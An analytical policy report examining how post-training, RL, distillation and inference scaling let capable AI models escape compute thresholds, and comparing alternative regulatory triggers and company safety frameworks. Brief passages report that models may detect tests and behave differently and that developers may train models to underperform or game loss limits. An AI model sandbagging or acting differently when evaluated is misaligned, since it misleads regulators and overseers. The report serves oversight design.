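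Frequent releases raise the number of models above the threshold. If a developer releases three versions of one large base model, all three count, because each version's total includes all the compute used to train the base. Anthropic's Fable 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 may be an example. Nesov guesses that 5.2 is the original model with more training, not the product of a new pretraining run. In such cases, a regulator would receive more paperwork but would not have many more distinct systems to examine.

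### Inference in deployment and inside training

Toby Ord expected problems with compute thresholds soon after the first reasoning models appeared. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argues that the effect depends on whether developers use the extra inference compute to run a model for customers or to train it.

The first case weakens thresholds directly. Ord gives a rule of thumb, in powers of ten:

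effective scale = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

If each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 powers of ten of training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The estimates behind this rule range from 0.5 to 1 power of ten, so the model could perform like one trained with anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The compute counted toward the legal threshold would still be 10²⁴ FLOP.

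Such large multipliers use a lot of compute, and many methods stop improving well before they reach them. They are most useful to someone with a few important problems. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. With 10,000 times as many tokens, it writes 10 million and uses 10¹⁸ FLOP on one question. A million such questions take 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as it took to train the model.

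The laws have so far left deployment compute out of the total, and Ord thinks adding it would not work well. The thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but inference compute depends on how each customer uses a model. The same weights would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, and the developer could not know the total in advance. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear.

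In the second case, the developer collects those million answers and trains the model to give them directly, without the long reasoning that produced them. Training on 1,000 tokens per answer adds almost no compute, but generating the answers took 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so the model's total doubles to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The American texts don't mention synthetic data, so under them the total could stay almost the same.

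A developer can repeat the cycle by having the improved model reason at length and then training it on the results. Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, as a precedent. It played against itself, choosing moves with a neural network and a search through possible moves, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, it still played at about the level of a human professional. Nobody has shown that language models can improve as much this way, and Ord lists several reasons why the process might stall.

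A company could spend months improving a model in-house. The compute it uses may well count toward the threshold, but Ord worries about timing because, as Ord reads it, the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when the model is deployed. The Commission's later guidelines partly address this, since a developer must give notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, it is harder to apply to a model that the developer never intends to sell. California requires large developers to report on the risks of using frontier models internally, but only for models above 10²⁶ operations.

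### Why capable models fall below the line

A model's training can fall below a compute threshold for three reasons, and a better count of the compute would address only one of them.

The laws already count fine-tuning and RL, so the uncounted post-training compute is mostly for teachers, reward models and synthetic data. Suppose a model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and also learned from a teacher with 10¹² active parameters, which made predictions for 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Those predictions took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Clearer rules that included them would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and put the model above a 10²⁶ threshold. A model that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still fall below it unless its teacher was much larger.

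Total training compute can understate a model's capability even when it includes all post-training, because some post-training improves performance more per operation than pretraining does. On suitable benchmarks, reasoning training improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. A model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning thus counts as 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the law, but might perform on those benchmarks like one pretrained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

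A regulator could try giving RL operations more weight. In this example, a weight of 90 would bring the total to 2 × 10²⁶. But a fixed weight would overstate later gains, because the returns to RL diminish. If RL compute then grew tenfold, as it did from o1 to o3, the weighted total would rise ninefold, to 1.8 × 10²⁷. On Epoch AI's public capability index, o3's gain over o1 was only about a third as large as o1's gain over GPT-4o. By the same measure as before, that smaller gain corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute. The weight would have to change with every new method and every increase in scale, so no statute could specify it.

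Better architectures, data and training methods reduce the compute needed at every stage, including pretraining. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute required for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Nesov thinks that pretraining methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using those methods could now match it with 10²⁶, which is the American threshold.

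The same arithmetic affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN cites Plan A, which would let researchers publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commentator in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier and a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov is less alarmed, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

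In Claude's case, incomplete counting is probably the least important of the three reasons, since McCandlish's figure includes RL. McCandlish credits better algorithms for many recent gains, but Anthropic's published data don't show whether those algorithms improved pretraining, RL or both. Either way, auditing the operation counts more strictly would leave most of these models below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch them for a while, but it would have to fall by almost two thirds every year to keep up with the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimates. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

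### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed training compute only as a first filter. They argued that regulators should base safety measures on the tests and risk assessments that follow, not on compute alone. They also expected that thresholds would need to be updated and supplemented with other measures. Later work mostly agrees. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also supports using compute as an initial filter, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors compute over other cost-based thresholds but recommends combining it with other measures.

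On this view, catching ordinary models is a tolerable error, because a regulator can release them from the extra duties. It could release GPT-4, for example, since far better models are now freely available. The EU has a procedure for this. The defence also still holds for most of the field, because a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP spares nearly every university and small company with almost no work for the regulator, and no other measure is available before training begins.

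When a compute filter misses a model, though, nobody has a reason to look at it again. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. California has no such remedy, so its 10²⁶ threshold can miss a frontier Claude model with no second stage to catch it. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore favours a low threshold with light initial duties, backed by some power to cover models below it. Catching R1 on compute alone would have required a threshold below about 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU's.

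California may stop using a compute threshold to decide which companies its basic rules cover. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Department of Technology's coming recommendations on how to define a frontier model must also consider whether developers can apply the definition in advance and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can easily apply a training-compute threshold in advance, but Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify it, since informed outsiders' estimates for its models had been off by a factor of three or more.

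## Proposals for a different trigger

A compute threshold misses a capable model when the developer gets more out of each operation than lawmakers expected. Researchers, companies and campaigners have suggested lower thresholds, separate limits on RL, and triggers based on other measures, such as test scores, company spending or pretraining loss. The proposals also differ in who can verify the measurement, how much of the gain from post-training they catch, and what they encourage developers to do instead. Capability tests catch these gains best, but the results come late and depend on how much inference the testers allow. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which would catch efficient pretraining but would not limit RL.

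### Lower and moving compute thresholds

The simplest change is to keep counting operations but lower the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists treaty proposals with limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2024 prices, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $700,000 and 10²¹ about $700. A limit of 10²¹ FLOP would therefore apply to students as well as companies.

Regulators could check a lower threshold in the same ways as the present ones. It would cover some models whose ability comes from post-training, but also every other model trained with as much compute. To cover DeepSeek-R1, the threshold would have to be below about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

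Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute to avoid scrutiny. Chips are expensive, so developers already have a reason to use less compute. The added effect of a threshold is therefore probably strongest just above it, where a developer can avoid scrutiny by trimming a run or moving work into a category the law doesn't count. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation, though that defence gets weaker each time lawmakers lower the threshold.

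Lawmakers could also update the threshold regularly, raising or lowering it depending on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall, because better methods halve the compute needed for that ability about every eight months. One meant to follow the leading models has to rise with the largest training runs, which grow about fourfold a year. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the falling threshold would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and the rising one 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 128 times higher.

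A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady, at about 15 models a year by Kumar and Manning's estimate if the threshold is a tenth of that run. But it would exempt increasingly capable models. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors think periodic updates to the threshold could work if only pretraining methods were improving. They doubt that updates are enough now, because developers keep adding new kinds of training whose effect on capability is poorly understood.

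*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses another option, which is to count all compute used to develop and deploy a model. This would cover RL, teacher models and long reasoning for users. However, the regulator would have to learn what a company's chips were doing, which is more intrusive than looking for one large training run. Counting this way could also encourage developers to release their weights and let customers run the model on their own machines, where nobody would count the operations.

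### Counting RL at a higher rate

A law could instead give each RL operation a weight, w:

weighted total = pretraining FLOP + w × RL FLOP

Epoch AI and its co-writers criticise the plain sum but don't propose any weights. If G is the compute-equivalent gain from RL, the weighted total matches the improvement when:

w = (G − 1) × pretraining FLOP ÷ RL FLOP

The table uses G = 10, Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models on suitable benchmarks.

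| RL compute relative to pretraining | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (the low estimate for R1-Zero) | 4,500 |
| 0.6% (the high estimate for R1-Zero) | 1,500 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 100% | 9 |

A weight of 1,500 on RL compute, fitted to R1-Zero, would make a model with equal pretraining and RL compute count as 1,501 times its pretraining compute. A weight of 9 would hardly change R1-Zero's total. A flat multiplier on total compute avoids this problem. If every model with reasoning training counted as ten times its actual compute, R1 would count as about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the EU's threshold. But most leading models now have such training, so the multiplier would work much like cutting the threshold tenfold for them.

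To check a weighted total, a regulator would need to know the compute used in each stage, which can't be worked out from chip-hours alone. Developers would also have a reason to keep their training from being classed as RL. They could have a model make many attempts at a task, then train it on the successful ones with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This would give them some of the benefit of RL without the higher weight, unless the law defined RL broadly enough to include it.

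### A separate limit on post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a separate limit for post-training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It would also require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty and verification proposals, and MIRI's is the only one that bans post-training above a specific amount of compute.

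The post-training limit is meant for models that predate the treaty. Developers have published the weights of many models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but MIRI's drafters think governments can still prevent large modifications to them.

The ban at 10²³ FLOP would stop the largest runs of 2026 but allow a repeat of the RL run that produced R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That run took 0.6–2 × 10²² FLOP, so a company with DeepSeek-V3's weights could use 5 to 17 times as much compute without reaching the ban, though it might need approval if the 10²² limit also covers post-training. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 was probably hundreds of times over the 10²³ limit.

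A limit on RL compute would also encourage developers to train their models on stronger models' answers. Phi-4-reasoning learned from o3-mini's answers before its RL stage, which used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the limit. A developer could also stay under the limit by splitting a long RL run into several short ones, unless inspectors added up their compute.

Inspectors might find it easier to count chips than operations. The treaty regulates clusters larger than 16 H100s. At the midpoint of Denain and Wu's utilisation range for RL, 10²³ FLOP takes about 220,000 H100-hours, or about 19 months on 16 H100s. A cluster of that size could match R1-Zero's RL compute in one to four months, although V3 is too large to train easily on so few chips.

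A model below the training limits could still gain ability from inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this problem by comparing models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens used to reach them. Scores levelled off as tokens increased in every period studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a MIRI fellowship, but the conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

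Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The main example is less reassuring because the increase is smaller. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Smaller models also use fewer operations per token, so if the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller model would use only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

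The trade-off between training and inference compute also varies by task. OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one had nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain workable but should allow for what inference can add.

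The report's greater concern is developers using inference to write training data for better models. Developers have been training smaller models on more text, which reduces the compute needed to generate each token. This trend would gradually loosen a post-training limit set in FLOP, because a model with half as many active parameters can do RL on twice as many tokens with the same number of operations.

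### Capability tests

MIRI's drafters would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do. A test score reflects gains from RL, distillation and better data, however much compute they took, so it avoids the counting problems described above. But a test score comes late, whereas a compute count can flag a model in advance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason laws use compute. Regulators could test saved versions of a model during training, but they would first need some other way to decide which training runs to watch.

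A legal test would also have to specify how much inference a model can use. In Ruiloba Portilla's example, a limit of 200,000 tokens would leave the smaller models below the chosen score, and a limit of 2 million would let them reach it. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that Claude Code, which gives Claude access to software tools, makes the model a far better programmer without further training.

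To verify a test result, someone outside the company needs access to the model. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A law based on test scores would need to guarantee such access at every covered company, including those that would rather not grant it.

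A capability trigger gives developers a reason to seek low scores. They could test with few tokens and poor tools, or train a model to do badly on the tested tasks. Models may also detect a test and behave differently, which Pachocki expects to become more common. But a developer might also escape the duties by removing the ability being tested, which would be welcome if that ability is helping with biological weapons.

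*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes a trigger based on how autonomously an AI agent operates. It argues that a compute threshold makes sense only if slightly more training never makes an acceptable agent much less acceptable. That assumption may hold for ordinary language models, but it fails for agents that depend heavily on inference, or when a new method achieves the same ability with much less training. Autonomy depends on how customers use an agent, so the developer may not know before release whether the agent will meet the trigger. A company could also add routine human approvals that make an agent look less autonomous than it is.

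### Company revenue and research spending

A law could cover every model from a company above a certain size. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already use revenue or spending, but only for companies that also meet a compute test. Without a compute test, a company-based trigger would cover all post-training gains at a large company and none at a small one. Epoch AI and its co-writers suggest organisation-level rules partly because they avoid arguments over which operations to count.

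Auditors can check revenue more easily than FLOP, but revenue is a poor guide to how much research a company does. Z.ai, with few paying users, spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year. Research spending would be a better measure. Anthropic spent nearly 20 times as much as Z.ai, so a threshold between them could be off by a factor of two and still separate them.

Companies could stay below a spending threshold by building on someone else's base model or hiring an outside firm to do the RL. A rule that adds up the spending of affiliated companies would not cover an independent contractor. The trigger also doesn't identify which models need attention. It would cover a large developer's smallest translation model along with its most capable agent, so regulators would still need tests or a compute count to choose between them.

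### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. Crossing a limit would require a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

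OpenAI could soon reach a loss of 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761 in November 2026. Reaching 0.70 from there would take about five months at the rate METR measured from February onwards, or about eleven at the slower average rate since GPT-4.5. Both estimates may be too long, because an unreleased OpenAI model already has a lower loss than Astra.

Loss has two advantages over compute as a trigger. Better algorithms and data lower loss, so a developer can't avoid the limit by training more efficiently. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute for this reason. Loss can also be measured throughout pretraining, so a developer can see that a model is approaching the limit and stop. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

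Pachocki concedes four drawbacks, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Different companies' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure is detached from evaluations that developers can act on.
- The limit ignores advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Davidmanheim illustrates the comparison problem with Anthropic's tokenizer, which splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's and so lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into 20% more tokens, that model would have a loss of 0.63 when the other has a loss of 0.76, and only the first would appear to have passed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were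 easy and that they had not yet proposed a specific rule. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. Companies usually want good scores, but under this limit they would want bad ones. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might need to read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It would sometimes be unclear whether a company was cheating, for example if it started training its models to predict several tokens at once.

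### The replies to Pachocki

Kaplan's main objection is that a loss limit ignores RL. By OpenAI's figures, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that a limit could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier and potentially less safe post-training. Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

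The shift to RL could be large. Suppose a developer divides its training compute equally between pretraining and RL, its total grows fourfold in a year, and the limit holds pretraining compute constant. All the growth then goes to RL, which increases sevenfold, and the post-training share rises from 50% to 88%. The share would rise further if better methods let the developer reach the same loss with less compute.

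That much RL might not make up for the lost pretraining progress. At the rate of gain from o1 to o3, a sevenfold increase in RL would add about 4 to 5.5 points to Epoch AI's index, which has been rising by 14 points a year. Improvements in RL methods could add more, but the limit would probably still slow progress.

Larsen and colleagues also expect the limit to slow progress, and they support it for that reason, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. But they think it plausible that post-training alone is enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the limit. They therefore favor adding other measures. This weakness would make the limit harmful only if companies adopted it in place of something better, a risk they consider smaller than the benefit of having a first standard.

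Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about stored-up algorithmic progress, which they call an overhang. Under the limit, companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them in a large run. If methods kept improving at the usual rate, a company that waited two years could get eight times as much out of the same chips and catch up quickly once the limit ended. A rival that stole the methods could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues note that other ways of slowing AI also create some kind of overhang, and they think the delay is still worthwhile unless the time gained is outweighed by the later burst of progress. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining algorithms.

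Zach Stein-Perlman, in a more critical comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that limiting individual models lets algorithmic progress accumulate, and prefers caps on compute, or else delays before companies deploy new models. Dario Amodei has proposed such a delay, in which companies would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

Kaplan would replace the loss limit with three measurements: a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would catch gains from RL, but the plan needs outside auditors inside the companies and, like other capability triggers, is vulnerable to deliberately weak test results. Kaplan disagrees with Larsen and colleagues mainly about whether the extra RL would be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced,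 and neither side offers an experiment that compares the two.

### One invented model

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In RL, the model generates 15 trillion tokens and trains on all of them, which takes another 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two thirds of it from post-training. On a hard question, the model writes a million tokens, which takes 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, not counting attention.

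The base model's loss is 0.90 on OpenAI's scale. The finished model scores 153 on a capability index when it can write a million tokens and 148 under an ordinary token limit. The company earned $200 million last year and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years.

| Trigger | Reading for this model | Does it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the EU | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
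| 10²⁵ FLOP, halved every eight months since August 2025 | Threshold is now 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest training run | Threshold is about 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, with RL weighted by 9 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, including inference for users | 7.2 × 10²⁴ at release | Only after 35 million hard questions |
| MIRI's training ban, 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ in pretraining alone | Yes |
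| MIRI's post-training ban, 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Capability score of 150 | 153 or 148 | Only with the larger token budget |
| Revenue of $500 million a year | $200 million | No |
| Development spending of $1 billion in three years | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Pretraining loss below 0.70 | 0.90 | No |

Several of these results depend on the company training its model through RL. If it could reach the same ability by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and cut its own RL to 4 × 10²² FLOP, the post-training ban would no longer apply and the weighted total would fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The unweighted total would be 2.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under even the falling threshold. The capability test, the spending trigger and MIRI's training ban would give the same results as before, though MIRI's ban also covers many weaker models.

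### Joining two triggers with "or"

A law can also apply when a model meets either of two tests. This reduces the number of dangerous models that escape but brings in more harmless ones. Requiring both tests has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. A spending trigger catches 70% and 20%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

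| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | Harmless models caught, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 60 | 90 |
| Spending alone | 70 | 180 |
| Compute or spending | 88 | 252 |
| Compute and spending | 42 | 18 |

The two triggers' errors may not be independent. If every dangerous model that the spending trigger misses also falls below the compute threshold, the "or" rule catches only the 70 that the spending trigger catches alone. The rule should therefore combine tests that fail for different reasons. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP combined with a loss limit of 0.70 would still miss the invented model, because neither gives RL enough weight. Adding a capability test to the compute threshold would catch it, provided the testers let the model use enough tokens.

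California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. MIRI's treaty sets separate limits for training and post-training, and a run violates it by exceeding either one. This makes avoidance harder, because a developer that moves compute from one stage to the other to stay under one limit may exceed the other.

Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. If the only initial duty is a $500,000 evaluation, moving from compute alone to "compute or spending" adds $81 million in evaluation costs for harmless models and catches 28 more dangerous ones. That is about $2.9 million for each additional dangerous model caught.

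## Reporting rules and company safety frameworks

EU and US state rules may require a new report when a developer improves a model after pretraining or after release, but none of them requires the developer to break down its training compute by stage. The EU can obtain a single total, while California and New York don't ask for one. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for a new assessment mainly when a model's capabilities change, so they take post-training into account but don't show how much of it a company did. A short standard disclosure would show the post-training share with little effort, but companies treat much of the information as secret.

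### Legal duties when a model changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It includes a form for compute records, which the Commission's AI Office can ask developers to show. The form has fields for the total FLOP and the method used to calculate it, but no separate line for RL. The Act also lets the Commission request further information to check compliance, so it could ask for a breakdown of the total.

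Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if a material change, such as further post-training, new tools or more inference compute, undermines that reasoning. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish updating the report before users get the new version. Even without such a change, they generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set amount of time, training compute or inference compute.

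California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. A large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat similar RL updates differently. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

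Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, which raises its score on a coding test from 60% to 75%. The update adds only 4% to training compute. In the EU, the gain in capability could require an updated Model Report before the new version is released. In California, the need for a new report would depend on the developer's definition of a substantial modification. The developer would not have to disclose the 4% increase in compute in either report.

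### What prompts a company to reassess

Early frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all since replaced, used "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half as many operations, a training run with the same FLOP count has twice the effective compute. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new tests after more than a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the trigger at a fourfold increase or six months, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

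In principle, effective compute could account for RL that greatly improves a model while using little compute. If RL adds 10% to a model's operations but improves it as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, effective compute rises tenfold, well past any of these triggers. But this requires estimating how much pretraining would produce the same improvement. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict how much further scaling would be safe before the next test.

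The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It requires a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. Two events require an additional analysis:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

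Neither trigger depends on compute, so a model that improves only through RL can require a new analysis. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. The internal trigger matters more now, because a rule tied to release would not require a report on a model that the company keeps for its own research.

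OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models and significant agents used only inside the company. It also covers updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable, and major changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on regular tests of its strongest models, with further tests for exceptional jumps in capability. It extends safety reviews to large internal deployments that could greatly accelerate AI research. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have changed their terms since 2025.

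| Framework | What prompts an assessment | Does post-training count? | Inference budget and tools in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months; a significantly more capable release; significantly greater risk from an internal model | Yes, through its effect on capability or risk | The rules for Risk Reports set neither |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model; an unexpectedly capable update; a major change in deployment; a significant internal agent | Yes, through its effect on capability | Highest-capability settings and best available supporting software, but no token figure |
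| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests; an exceptional jump in capability; some large internal deployments | Yes, through its effect on capability | Suitable supporting software, but no token figure |

Without a token figure, tests can be weak. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best. When success is easy to recognise, a test with a single attempt can greatly understate what a user could achieve by trying repeatedly.

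### Deciding whether capability has jumped

A capability trigger depends on someone recognising a jump in capability. Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns AI that automates research, and a company can meet it by doubling its rate of progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times more compute and three times better efficiency, or nine times more effective compute. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase.

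To apply the threshold, Anthropic must rule out simpler explanations for faster progress, such as more staff or more compute. If a company had increased its RL compute tenfold that year, the extra compute might explain the faster progress. An outside reviewer can't tell whether it does without knowing how much compute the company used at each stage.

Judgements about this threshold have been subjective. In early 2026, Anthropic's models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge the models' abilities, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already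 crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. However, it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's research and the second is about a single model. The distinction affects oversight because the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold. For other reports, the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, and that review can stay private.

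### Logging compute by type of work

A record of how a company uses its chips would give reviewers firmer evidence. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one as a way to verify a slowdown, in which companies would move compute from improving AI to serving customers and other uses. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data. For inference, the log gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
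2. Staff convert the different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours. With help from AI, they divide the jobs into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. They also estimate how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to their compute.
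4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In the example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers and also produces text the company later trains on. Safety classifiers and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. In the slowdown example, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

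The random sample makes it risky to disguise large projects. If a company has mislabelled a tenth of its non-capabilities research, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it has mislabelled 2%, the chance is 45% for one report but 97% over six reports, which cover about three months. The public descriptions must still be clear enough for a reader to recognise the mislabelled work.

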